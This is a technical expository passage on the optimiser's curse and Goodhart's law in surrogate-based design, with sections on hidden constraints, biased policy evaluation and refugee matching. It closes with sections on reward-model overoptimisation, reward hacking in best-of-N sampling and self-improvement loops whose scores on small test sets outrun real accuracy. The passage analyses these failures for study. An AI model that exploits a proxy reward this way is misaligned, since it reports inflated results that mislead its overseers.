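Each additional learned constraint gives the surrogate another way to be wrong. Suppose there are five limits and, for each one, 30 cheap designs that break it by 1 and comfortably meet the other four. The surrogate can then be wrong about any of 150 designs, and the probability of at least one mistake rises from 50% with one limit to 97% with five.

A design that breaks several limits at once is less likely to be accepted by mistake. If it breaks two limits by 1 each and the errors are independent, both surrogates must wrongly predict that their limits are met, which happens for about one such design in 1,900. But among 1,000 such designs, the probability that at least one is accepted is still 40%.

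The selected design often has several active constraints, and it is feasible only if none of their residuals is positive. If the residuals are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the probability of this is 25% for two active constraints and 3% for five. The probability is higher if the residuals tend to have the same sign. In the satellite study, the two active constraints depend on almost entirely separate uncertain quantities, so the design would probably meet both only about a quarter of the time.

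Random samples also contain few designs near a corner where several limits meet. *When Candidate Pools Miss Active Constraints* (2026), a study of electromagnetic and thermal design, considers N random designs in a box and a best design that lies against k of its sides. A design's total gap is the sum of its distances to those k sides, and the smallest total gap in the sample shrinks only as N^(−1/k). If each side of the box has length 1, the share of designs with a total gap below s is s^k/k! for s up to 1, so the smallest total gap among N designs is about (k!/N)^(1/k). For 1,000 designs, this is 0.001 with one side and 0.65 with five. Training data drawn at random have the same gap, so the surrogate often extrapolates at such a corner.

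### Hidden constraints

A limit can also be missing from the problem given to the optimiser. Le Digabel and Wild (2015) call this a *hidden* constraint in *A Taxonomy of Constraints in Simulation-Based Optimization*. It usually becomes known when a simulation crashes. For example, a simulator that takes the logarithm of an input fails when the input is zero or negative. If the problem does not state "x > 0", the optimiser can discover that limit only by violating it. The crash shows that the design failed, but not how far it was from working.

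Some violations cause no crash. Le Digabel and Wild found the earliest use of the term in a 1967 study of condenser design. After each calculation, the engineers had to check that the Reynolds number, which indicates how turbulent a flow is, was high enough for their equations to apply. Without that check, they could have accepted a meaningless result.

Failed evaluations are awkward for surrogates because they add no value to fit. In the setting of Gramacy and Lee (2010), in *Optimization Under Unknown Constraints*, the simulator still returns a response when a design breaks a limit, so testing an infeasible design can improve the surrogate. A crashed simulation returns nothing of the kind. Bussemaker, Saves and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate-Based Optimization of System Architectures Subject to Hidden Constraints*, cite a wing study in which up to 60% of the designs failed and an airfoil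 study in which up to 82% did. They compare three ways to handle the failures:

- Leave them out of the training data. The optimiser may then propose the same failing design repeatedly, because nothing in the data counts against it.
- Fill in a deliberately poor value, such as the surrogate's prediction made worse by a multiple of its standard deviation.
- Fit a second model that predicts the probability that an evaluation will succeed, and consider only designs above a minimum probability.

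The third approach worked best in their tests. It solved a jet-engine design problem in which half of the evaluations fail.

Hidden constraints make the selection bias worse because a surrogate fitted only to successful runs scores every design, including those whose runs will crash. Nothing then steers the search away from a failing region, and it can select a design there because the prediction is too optimistic. *ShapeBench* (2026), a benchmark for aerodynamic design, warns of a similar problem with stated constraints. If the optimiser maximised the predicted lift-to-drag ratio without enforcing the constraints, it would move to airfoils for which the surrogate's own confidence score approaches zero.

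### Failed simulations in wing design

*WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a search ends with a design that the simulator can evaluate. Each wing has 38 design variables, and the goal is the highest ratio of lift to drag. The surrogate is a learned aerodynamic model that scores a wing in about a second. The oracle is a flow simulation that builds a mesh around the wing, then computes the flow at three speeds. Each simulation took about 30 processor-core hours on average. A wing is valid only if all three flow calculations succeed. Each run could use up to 4,096 surrogate predictions and 32 flow simulations.

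Yang and colleagues compared five search methods on three tasks (low, nominal and high lift) and ran each method ten times per task. Three of the methods used CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that samples designs around a moving centre.

- The *no-feedback* search used all its surrogate predictions first, kept an archive of the 64 best designs and simulated the top 32.
- The *selection-only* search built its archive in the same way, but used each simulation result to decide which archived design to test next.
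- The *feedback-guided* search alternated between 128 surrogate predictions and one simulation. Each result changed its estimates of a design's score and chance of success, and so changed the designs it generated next.

The fourth method used the same feedback but had differential evolution as its generator. The fifth, SMAC3, used no pretrained surrogate and learned only from its 32 simulations. At the end, each method recommended the best wing it had simulated successfully, or an untested one if every simulation had failed.

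| Method | Valid final designs out of 10 (low, nominal, high lift) | Mean lift-to-drag ratio of the valid designs |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES, no feedback | 0, 4, 5 | none, 33.2, 32.1 |
| CMA-ES, selection only | 0, 4, 5 | none, 33.2, 32.1 |
| CMA-ES, feedback-guided | 6, 10, 10 | 16.8, 33.0, 31.6 |
| Differential evolution, feedback-guided | 10, 10, 10 | 17.5, 31.1, 27.1 |
| SMAC3 | 9, 7, 6 | 10.6, 17.0, 12.8 |

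Re-ranking the archive did not help, because its designs tended to fail together. On the nominal task, about 26% of the no-feedback simulations succeeded. If successes had been independent, 32 straight failures would have occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 runs, but they occurred in six runs out of ten. The archive came from a search over one surrogate, so its designs shared that surrogate's errors, and testing them in a different order could not add a different kind of wing.

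When the archive searches succeeded, they found slightly better wings, so comparing only the valid designs would have favoured them. But the feedback-guided CMA-ES search ended with a valid design more often, by 57 percentage points on average (95% interval 37 to 77). Feedback may not explain the whole difference, because the methods also differed in when they used their surrogate predictions.

The benchmark also tested AI agents that write their own analysis code, and one of their runs shows the bias on a small scale. The agent first chose a sharply swept wing with a predicted ratio of 20.6, but the simulator could not build a mesh for it. The agent then reduced the sweep from 48 to 37 degrees. The surrogate predicted 18.3 for this second wing, but the simulation gave 16.0. The third wing had a higher predicted ratio, 19.1, but a lower simulated one, 15.7.

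The failures were hard to predict. Yang and colleagues trained three standard classifiers on records of 4,544 earlier designs and measured each one's AUC, the probability that it gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen failing design than to a randomly chosen working one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In cross-validation, which tests classifiers on records held out of training, the AUC was 0.65 to 0.71. On 3,840 designs proposed by the four surrogate-assisted searches, it ranged from 0.41 to 0.75, depending on the task and classifier.

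Part of this change may come from the labels, since the wings in the earlier records and the benchmark were simulated under different flight conditions. But the AUC also fell, to between 0.52 and 0.63, when the classifiers were trained on the most typical 85% of the earlier designs and tested on the remaining 15%. A classifier that works on ordinary designs can therefore be least useful on the unusual ones an optimiser proposes.

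Yang and colleagues caution that a failed simulation does not prove that a wing is physically infeasible. They reran the meshing step for 1,913 failed wings with the original published script, and 1,912 failed again. With 129 mesh layers instead of 81, however, 604 of those wings produced an acceptable mesh, though some might still have failed in the flow calculation, which they did not rerun. Time limits accounted for another 31% of the failures among the five search methods, and some of those runs might have finished on faster computers. The hidden constraint in this benchmark therefore depends partly on the simulator and its settings.

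## Systematic model error that accuracy tests do not reveal

The calculations so far mostly treat a surrogate's errors as *random estimation error*, which averages to zero over many repetitions of the study. A surrogate can also have a *bias*, a gap between its average prediction and the true response, and an optimiser can exploit this as easily as random error. Bias can arise in two ways:

- *Misspecification* means that the surrogate cannot represent the true response, as when the response is curved and the surrogate is a straight line. The resulting bias remains even with unlimited data.
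- *Regularisation* is a penalty on large coefficients or complicated functions, which stops a surrogate from following the noise in its data. It pulls predictions away from the truth, most strongly where data are scarce. This bias disappears if data accumulate everywhere and the penalty becomes weaker as they do.

### Why held-out accuracy describes the wrong designs

As in the reactor example, a held-out test mostly measures the error on the kinds of design common in the data. Suppose one design in a thousand is nearly optimal, and a surrogate is typically wrong by 10 units on those designs and by 1 unit on the rest. Its root-mean-square error on held-out designs is only 1.05 units. Once an optimiser has narrowed its search to the nearly optimal designs, the surrogate's errors are almost ten times as large.

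Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, derive a bound that shows the problem. Suppose that every near-optimal design is truly better than every other design by at least γ. The surrogate can rank a near-optimal design below a worse one only if at least one of the two predictions is wrong by γ/2 or more. The probability of a wrong ranking is therefore at most

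(4/γ²) × (mean squared error on near-optimal designs + mean squared error on the rest)

The two errors count equally here, however rare near-optimal designs are in the data. Lyu and colleagues identify the mismatch between the training data and near-optimal designs as the dominant source of error. They conclude that if the data and those designs are far enough apart, no offline method can avoid over-optimistic extrapolation. They recommend training surrogates to rank designs instead of predicting values. This may lead to better choices of design, but one cannot tell from a ranking alone whether the top design meets a limit.

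The search method can make the mismatch worse. With a neural network, a common method is gradient ascent, which starts from a known design and repeats the step

x_{k+1} = x_k + η∇f̂(x_k)

Here f̂ is the predicted value, ∇f̂ points in the direction in which f̂ rises fastest, and η sets the step size. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues explain in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) that valid designs often occupy a thin region of a high-dimensional space. If the model overestimates designs outside that region, the steps lead out of it, towards designs that perform badly or are invalid. Kim and colleagues call this *objective hacking*.

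A short calculation shows why gradient ascent finds errors that random test designs miss. Suppose a design has d variables and the true response is flat nearby, but the surrogate's slope in each variable is wrong by a random amount with standard deviation s. A step of length r in a random direction typically changes the prediction by about rs, because the slope errors largely cancel. A step of the same length along the surrogate's gradient raises the prediction by about rs√d, because it moves every variable in the direction that increases the prediction, so the errors add up. With 100 variables, the false gain from the gradient step is ten times the typical error from the random step.

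### A straight line fitted to a response with a peak

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) studies the same problem in decisions about people, such as which discount to offer each customer. A *policy* is a rule that assigns a treatment to each person. In *model-based evaluation*, the analyst uses a fitted model to predict the outcomes a new policy would have produced. The policy corresponds to the selected design and the model to the surrogate.

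Let Q*(x, t) be the true average outcome for people with characteristics x who receive treatment t, and let Q̂(x, t) be the prediction. If the evaluation model is fitted to separate data, its estimate of the value of policy π is too high on average by

E[Q̂(x, π(x)) − Q*(x, π(x))]

This average is over the treatments that the policy selects, not those that people received in the past.

In the first example, the treatment is a single number t between 0 and 1, such as a dose. The true outcome rises in a straight line from 0 at t = 0 to a peak of y_max at t = t₀, then falls in a straight line to 0 at t = 1. Past doses are spread evenly, there is no noise and the data are unlimited. The analyst fits a line through the origin, ŷ = βt. Least squares gives

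β̂ = E[t·f(t)]/E[t²] = [(1 + t₀)y_max/6]/(1/3) = (1 + t₀)y_max/2

where f(t) is the true outcome. The line slopes upwards, so the optimiser picks t = 1. The predicted outcome there is (1 + t₀)y_max/2 and the true outcome is zero.

The mean squared error is (1 − t₀)(3 + t₀)y_max²/12, which approaches zero as the peak moves towards t = 1. With a peak height of 100:

| Position of the peak, t₀ | Variance explained by the line | Predicted outcome at t = 1 | True outcome at t = 1 |
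|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 61% | 95 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 96% | 99.5 | 0 |
| 0.999 | 99.6% | 99.95 | 0 |

The overestimate grows as the fit improves. If the outcome had to be at least 90 and the peak were at 0.99, the model would predict an outcome of 99.5 at the selected dose, but the true outcome would be 0.

One test at t = 1 would expose the error, but refitting the line would not correct it, because one new result hardly changes a line fitted to a very large dataset. Testing selected designs and refitting works only if the surrogate is flexible enough to fit the new results.

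Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the sudden drop from the peak to zero is artificial. They needed it because the example has only one variable. They argue that a problem with many characteristics and treatments has many more rare combinations in which a model can be badly wrong without much effect on its average accuracy.

### A correct model family with ridge regression

The second example uses a model that can represent the truth exactly. An agency sends refugees to location A (t = 0) or location B (t = 1). Each refugee has one characteristic x, which follows a standard normal distribution, and the true outcome is bx plus noise in both locations, with b > 0. Location makes no difference, so every policy has an average outcome of zero. The analyst fits

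ŷ = β₁t + β₂x + β₃tx

The last term is an *interaction*, which lets x have a larger effect in one location than in the other. The true coefficients are 0, b and 0.

Suppose that the agency has sent almost everyone to B. For those refugees tx equals x, so the data determine the sum β₂ + β₃ accurately but not the two coefficients separately. Ordinary least squares would give unbiased but very erratic estimates of each. Ridge regression stabilises them by minimising

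(1/n)Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² + λ(β₁² + β₂² + β₃²)

Among all pairs that add up to b, the penalty is smallest when β₂ and β₃ are both b/2. The model then correctly predicts bx in B but wrongly predicts bx/2 in A. If b = 10, a refugee with x = −2 has a predicted outcome of −20 in B and −10 in A, although the true average is −20 in both. The resulting policy sends everyone with a negative x to A. The average gain estimated from the model is b/(2√(2π)), or about 0.2b, but the true gain is zero.

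Bastani and colleagues prove that, as the dataset grows, the prediction error can approach zero and models fitted to independent datasets can become almost identical, while the false gain stays above about 0.13b. However, in their proof the share of refugees in A shrinks as the dataset grows, and the penalty stays large relative to that share. If the share were fixed and the penalty vanished, the false gain would vanish too. The result is therefore a warning about rarely tried options, not about large datasets in general.

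### Four common justifications for model-based evaluation

Researchers who evaluate a policy with a model usually offer one or more of these reasons for trusting the result:

- **The model is accurate, stable and calibrated.** Calibration means, for example, that about 40% of the people with a predicted 40% chance of employment find work. These checks use the past distribution of treatments, so a large error on a rare treatment barely affects them. Stability is no protection either, since a bias can be the same in every resample.
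- **Past treatments were random.** Random assignment makes the people who received different treatments comparable. It does not make a straight line fit a peak, and it does not provide much data on a treatment that few people received.
- **The model family contains the truth.** This rules out the first example but not the second, where regularisation causes the bias.
- **Separate data were used to choose and to evaluate.** *Sample splitting* means fitting one model to choose the policy and another, on different data, to evaluate it. The two models then have independent random errors, but if the same method produces both, they have the same bias.

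The straight line satisfies every condition except the third, and the ridge regression satisfies all four.

Bastani and colleagues searched the journal *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024 to find out how common model-based evaluation is. A language model screened the titles and abstracts of 875 papers, and the researchers read the 111 that it flagged. They kept 55 papers that estimated a model from data, used it to optimise a decision and reported an improvement. Of these, 53 relied on model-based evaluation, and 35 of the 53 used exactly the same model to choose the policy and to evaluate it. Accuracy was the most common justification, given in 25 papers, followed by stability in 19. Only four papers fitted a separate evaluation model to held-out data. Nine reported confidence intervals for the improvement, but none of these intervals accounted for the optimisation.

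The survey covers one journal and does not show that any particular reported gain was false. The refugee-matching simulation tests more directly how large a false gain can be.

### The refugee-matching simulation

In 2018 Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues proposed an algorithm for choosing where refugees settle, in *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment*. It uses past records to predict each refugee's chance of finding work in each location, then assigns refugees to maximise total predicted employment within each location's capacity. According to the same predictions, employment would rise from about 34% to 47% in the American data and from 15% to 26% in the Swiss data.

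Bastani and colleagues built an artificial version of the American problem in which no assignment could help. It has 43 locations, and the refugees' characteristics have the frequencies reported in the 2018 study. A refugee's chance of employment is the average of a personal score, f_X, and a location score, f_L. If location t has cₜ places and all the places are filled, expected total employment is

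½Σᵢ f_X(xᵢ) + ½Σₜ cₜ f_L(t)

Neither sum depends on where each refugee is placed. The researchers trained prediction models on 33,000 artificial refugees, optimised the placement of 1,000 others and repeated the placement step 250 times with new refugees.

Gradient-boosted trees, the type of model used in the 2018 study, produced false gains of around 60%, and two other types of model produced smaller ones. The researchers also evaluated the assignments with models refitted to random resamples of the training data, a method that another refugee-matching study had used. This reduced the false gain for gradient-boosted trees, though it remained large, and did not help for a regularised regression.

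The simulation shows that a large predicted gain is weak evidence that matching works, because the same procedure can produce one when matching has no effect. Bastani and colleagues stress that the simulation does not show that the original programmes had no effect, since they built the absence of an effect into their artificial data. The size of the false gain also depends on the simulation's settings, and under other settings the other two types of model had larger biases than the trees.

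### The reply with estimates that do not rely on the model

Bastani and colleagues sent their critique to the refugee-matching researchers before publishing it. The researchers responded with *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026), which re-evaluates the American results using methods that do not depend on the model being right.

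The simplest method is *inverse probability weighting*. It uses only refugees whom the agency had already sent to the location the algorithm recommends, and divides each refugee's outcome by the probability of that placement. The estimate uses no predictions, so errors in the model cannot inflate it. But few refugees qualify. With 43 locations of equal size, the historical and recommended placements would match for only about 23 in every 1,000.

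An *augmented* version uses the model but corrects it:

V̂ = (1/N)Σᵢ [Q̂(xᵢ, gᵢ) + Mᵢ(yᵢ − Q̂(xᵢ, gᵢ))/pᵢ]

Here gᵢ is the recommended location, yᵢ is the observed outcome and pᵢ is the probability of the historical placement. Mᵢ is 1 if the historical placement matches the recommended one and 0 otherwise. The estimate starts from the model's prediction and adds the errors observed where the placements match, weighted so that these cases represent everyone. If the placement probabilities are correct, the estimate is correct on average even when the model is wrong.

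For the original data, models and assignments, the estimated gains over the observed employment rate of 33.7% were:

| Method | Gain in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based, as in 2018 | 13.2 | not given |
| Inverse probability weighting | 14.2 | −0.4 to 28.8 |
| Augmented weighting | 9.6 | −4.5 to 23.6 |
| Augmented, with match rates estimated for each location | 10.8 | 1.1 to 20.6 |

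Bansak and colleagues repeated the analysis with newer data, other models and other assignment procedures. Across all ten set-ups, the estimates that correct the model or do not use it ranged from 1.6 to 20.7 points, and most of the intervals excluded zero. The estimates are not independent, because the two sets of refugees overlap in time and each yields several estimates.

The reply concludes that the winner's curse did not drive the original results. The estimates make it unlikely that the whole predicted gain was false, but the intervals are too wide to rule out a substantial overestimate. A true gain of half the predicted size would fit every row of the table.

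Bansak and colleagues suggest that regularisation, by flattening predictions, made their models understate how much better some locations are for some people. A model will understate the gain from matching if the penalty flattens real differences between locations. In the ridge example, regularisation has the opposite effect, because the penalty flattens the effect of x in one location when that effect is the same everywhere, which creates a difference that does not exist.

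### A randomised trial in Switzerland

Later in 2026, a randomised trial provided evidence that does not depend on a model of the missing outcomes. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial*, report on about 2,000 refugee cases that the Swiss authorities placed between 2020 and 2023. Half were assigned to the canton the algorithm recommended, and half to a canton drawn at random under the same quotas. Over the first three years, the algorithm raised the share of months in employment by 2.2 percentage points (95% interval 0.05 to 4.33), from a baseline of 22.3%.

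Individual employment in the 36th month, the outcome most comparable with the 2018 study's prediction, rose by 4.6 points (0.8 to 8.5) rather than the predicted 11. The optimiser's curse may explain part of the shortfall, but the trial also differed from the original calculation in having nationality quotas, placing cases one at a time as they arrived and using fewer characteristics.

A better check is to compare the trial's results with the gain predicted for the policy that the authorities actually used. For cases placed in 2022 and 2023, the model predicted a gain of 3.0 points and the trial measured 3.9 (1.1 to 6.7). The model also predicted a gain for cases placed in 2020 and 2021, but the measured effect was indistinguishable from zero. The researchers attribute this to the pandemic, which changed the labour market after the first models were trained. They had not planned to compare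 the two periods. The trial is good evidence that matching can raise employment, but it does not show how accurate the predictions for the American programme were.

### Which errors shrinkage and sample splitting can repair

Sample splitting and shrinkage with a correct prior both remove the overestimate caused by random estimation error, but neither corrects the error in the straight-line example. A second unlimited dataset gives the same line, and so does any prior on the slope that allows it. The analyst needs a model that can represent the peak, or a test at the selected dose.

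Regularisation bias is less clear-cut, because ridge regression is a form of shrinkage. Its estimate is the posterior mean under a prior in which all the coefficients are independent and normal, with mean zero and the same variance. Selection does not bias a posterior mean when the prior is correct, but the ridge example still has a false gain because it is only one of two cases that this prior treats as equally plausible: x matters equally in both locations, or x matters only in B. The prediction of bx/2 in A is right on average over the two cases. For refugees with a negative x, it is too high in the first case, which is the one in the example, and too low in the second.

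By choosing this prior, the analyst thus assumes an answer to the question that the evaluation should settle, which is whether different people do better in different locations. If the analyst instead assumed that the interaction had a tenth of the main effect's standard deviation, the estimated interaction would fall from b/2 to about b/100, and the false gain would shrink by about 98%. But if the interaction were real, the same prior would badly understate the gain. There are too few refugees in A for the data to correct either mistake, and splitting those refugees between models leaves even fewer for each.

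Outcomes for the selected options can correct all of these errors. The refugee records contain some of these outcomes, because the agency had by chance already made some of the recommended placements. A dataset of past reactors will almost never contain the design that an optimiser selects, so the engineer has to run the oracle on that design.

Bastani and colleagues think the problem is worst with "medium data". The refugee problem has roughly 30,000 records, which is enough to fit models that pass the usual checks. An estimate made without a model would be unbiased, but with only this many records it is too noisy to show whether the models' more precise estimate is biased.

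## Goodhart's law and the effect of optimising harder

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it to control something. *Goodhart's law* is now better known in the wording of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A surrogate's prediction is a measure that correlates with the oracle's output across typical designs, and optimising it makes it a target. Whether searching harder merely wastes effort or makes the chosen design worse depends on the kind of error in the surrogate, which Goodhart's law does not specify.

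### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. The benzene reactor can illustrate all of them, with some invented details:

- *Regressional.* The test results contain noise, so the surrogate's predictions contain errors. The design with the highest predicted flow probably has a favourable error. This is the optimiser's curse.
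- *Extremal.* The optimiser moves to an unusual combination of temperature and tube size, where the relationship that the surrogate learned no longer holds. The surrogate may be too simple, or a different process may take over, for example if the membrane cracks above a certain temperature.
- *Causal.* Suppose the data come from working plants whose operators use a high flow of sweep gas only when the catalyst is fresh. The surrogate credits the gas with the extra benzene. An engineer who raises the gas flow in a plant with an old catalyst will be disappointed.
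- *Adversarial.* A membrane supplier learns which laboratory test feeds the surrogate and tunes its samples to do well in that test.

The causal variant can't arise from the 1,000 random designs in the original study, because the simulation set every input directly. The adversarial variant requires a second agent with its own goals, which surrogate optimisation lacks, since the surrogate has no goals and the optimiser only maximises a score. But gradient ascent can still find errors that make a design look better than it is, about as efficiently as an opponent would.

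Manheim and Garrabrant write that the regressional effect cannot be avoided, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest of the four to beat, by using Bayes' rule. These claims are compatible because shrinkage corrects the forecast for the chosen design, but the raw prediction still exceeds the true value. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because ordinary designs carry little information about how the relationship changes elsewhere.

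### More search with independent normal errors

Let G be a design's true value and M = G + ξ its predicted value. Suppose that G is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, and that the error ξ is independent of G and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Let w = τ²/(τ² + σ²), the same weight as in the shrinkage formula. Then

Cov(G − wM, M) = τ² − w(τ² + σ²) = 0

Because the variables are jointly normal, zero covariance means that G − wM is independent of M. It also has mean zero, so

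E[G | M = m] = wm

The optimiser looks only at the predictions, so this holds for the selected design too. If κ is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, the best of N designs has an average predicted value of κ√(τ² + σ²) and an average true value of w times that. With τ = σ = 1:

| Designs compared, N | Average predicted value of the winner | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
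| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.87 | 3.44 |

More search improves the selected design but makes its forecast less accurate. The true value rises by only a fixed fraction of the predicted gain, here one half.

This reassuring result applies to the quantity the optimiser maximises, not to a learned constraint. With a learned constraint, each additional cheap but infeasible candidate makes the optimiser more likely to accept an infeasible design, as in the earlier example with normal errors.

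### Heavy-tailed errors

The *tail* of a distribution describes how quickly the probability of large values falls. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that whether more selection helps can depend on the tail of the error distribution.

Suppose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the engineer picks at random among all designs whose predicted value is at least m. A design with true value g qualifies only if its error is at least m − g.

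If the error is exponential with mean 0.1, the probability that it exceeds x is exp(−10x). For any m above 1, a design worth 1 is e¹⁰ times as likely to qualify as a design worth 0. Raising m further does not change this ratio, so the mix of designs that qualify stays the same. Their average true value reaches 0.90 when the engineer keeps the top 10%, and it remains 0.90 if the engineer keeps a smaller share.

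A power law has a heavier tail. Suppose the error is always at least 0.1 and exceeds any larger x with probability (0.1/x)³. The best design is now (m/(m − 1))³ times as likely to qualify as the worst. This ratio is 1,331 at m = 1.1, but 8 at m = 2 and 1.4 at m = 10. The average true value of the qualifying designs works out as m/(2m − 1) for m of at least 1.1:

| Minimum predicted value, m | Share of designs that qualify | Average true value |
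|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 in 20 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 1 in 560 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 in 2,700 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1 in 850,000 | 0.53 |

A random design is worth 0.5 on average, so choosing only designs with extremely high predictions loses nearly all of the gain from selection. When the errors have a heavy tail, a very high prediction is most likely due to one huge error, so it provides almost no information about the design. The predictions still look excellent across all designs, where their correlation with the true values is 0.96.

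El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selecting a share smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is that correlation, can be counterproductive. The rule gives 35% and 30% for these two examples, but the true value keeps rising until the share shrinks to about 10% and 8%, so the rule is too strict here. The paper's formulas for this case also misplace a factor of √12, which comes from the standard deviation of a uniform distribution.

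*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves more general versions. Both assume that the error is independent of the true value. If the error has a heavy tail, sufficiently heavier than that of the true value, the average true value under extreme selection returns to that of a random draw. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and the true values have no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit as selection becomes more extreme.

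Few design problems meet these conditions exactly. A reactor cannot produce more benzene than its methane supply allows, so its true values have an upper limit. Most surrogates also have bounded errors on a bounded design space, so those errors cannot strictly be heavy-tailed. In practice, the effect of optimising harder depends on whether the errors look heavy-tailed over the range that the search can reach. A random forest that averages past results never predicts a value outside their range, but a high-degree polynomial can have very large errors at the edge of its data.

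The tail of the true values also matters. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that when both tails follow power laws and the true values have the heavier one, the correlation between estimated and true values among the top candidates approaches 1. Hard selection therefore works well when a few designs are far better than the rest and extreme errors are comparatively rare.

### Errors that grow away from the data

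Heavy-tailed errors can cancel the gain from optimising, but they do not make the selected design worse than a random one if they are independent of the designs' true quality. If the errors are larger for bad designs, the selected design can be worse than a random one, even without heavy tails.

Suppose a search covers equal numbers of familiar designs, which lie near the data, and unfamiliar ones. The true values of the familiar designs are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the surrogate predicts them perfectly. The unfamiliar designs all have a true value of −4, and the surrogate's errors on them are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2.

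| Designs of each kind | Best familiar design, predicted and true | Best unfamiliar design, predicted | Best unfamiliar design, true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | −0.92 | −4 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.48 | −4 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.72 | −4 |

With ten or a thousand designs of each kind, the optimiser usually returns a good familiar design, but with a million it usually returns an unfamiliar one that is worse than almost any familiar design. The predictions are unbiased for every design and the errors are all normally distributed. The larger spread of the errors far from the data is enough to turn the gain from optimising into a loss.

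Kwa and colleagues give a similar warning about their own theorem. In their counterexample, the errors are unbiased and normal but occur only for designs of middling value, and extreme selection then brings no gain in true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a more extreme example, in which the error has the same mean and variance at every true value but a heavier tail at lower true values. As selection becomes stricter, the average true value of the selected designs falls without limit.

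*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies a search that draws N candidates at random and returns the one with the highest predicted value. A candidate must be drawn to be returned, so its chance of being returned is at most N times its chance in a single draw. Therefore, without any assumption about tails or independence, the mean squared error on the selected candidate is at most N times that on random candidates.

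If a surrogate's typical error on random designs is 0.1, its typical error on the best predicted design out of 100 can be as large as 1. If the designs are equally good and the errors are independent and normal, it is only about 0.25. The engineer cannot determine from an accuracy test on random designs which of these figures is closer to the truth.

### Measured curves for reward models

Researchers have measured the effect of harder optimisation most thoroughly on *reward models*. A reward model is a surrogate for human judgement, usually a neural network that predicts how highly people would rate a language model's answer. In *best-of-N sampling*, the language model writes N answers and the user receives the one with the highest predicted rating.

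*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurements. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the oracle. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgements and then optimised against these smaller models. They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the distribution of chosen answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N.

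The oracle's score first rose and then fell. For best-of-N and for reinforcement learning, which trains the language model to produce answers with high predicted ratings, the fitted curves were

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-N

R(d) = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

with different constants α and β for the two methods. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000 well. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their curves turned down later. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly beat chance.

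Independent normal error cannot produce such a decline. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to the extremal variant, in which the chosen answers move outside the reward model's training data. Kwa and colleagues found some support for this kind of explanation when they tested two open reward models. The models' scores had mostly light tails, which suggests that their errors do too. Kwa and colleagues conclude that large errors probably coincide with poor answers, as with the unfamiliar designs above, though a stronger search might still find heavy tails.

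More recent studies also find this decline, but not in every case. Huang and colleagues saw accuracy on school mathematics problems rise and then fall as N grew, and proved that best-of-N must degrade in some problems once N is large. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, trained small reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. They applied each model to 800 prompts, with 12,600 answers per prompt. Some runs showed the rise and fall. In others the reward model's scores disagreed with the oracle's throughout, and the best policy was not to select at all.

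The expected true reward can change direction more than once as N grows, although Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that it has at most one turning point, whatever the true reward is. For example, suppose the true reward is 1 for answers below the 50th percentile of predicted rating and for those between the 90th and 99th, and 0 for the rest. The expected true reward is then 0.5ᴺ + 0.99ᴺ − 0.9ᴺ, which falls from 0.59 at N = 1 to 0.37 at N = 3, climbs to 0.71 at N = 25 and then falls towards zero. The theorem's conclusion holds if the true reward changes direction at most once as the predicted rating increases. Otherwise, someone who stops increasing N at the first decline may miss a higher expected reward at a larger N.

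Selection noise can also build up over repeated rounds. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (October 2026) examines language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a change if it scores better on a small set of test questions. After many rounds, the score on that set exceeded accuracy on 600 separate questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256.

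In theory, such a loop can also get steadily worse while appearing to improve. If every proposed change does slight harm, the loop still accepts the ones that happen to score well. An early experiment seemed to show this effect, but a larger, pre-registered one did not reproduce it. In the larger experiment, the loops with 16 questions ended 0.6 points below their starting accuracy on one task, which is within the noise, while their own scores rose by 12.5 points. On a question-classification task, they gained about 14 points with each of two models. These results are therefore stronger evidence of inflated forecasts than of real decline.

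### Optimising less as a remedy

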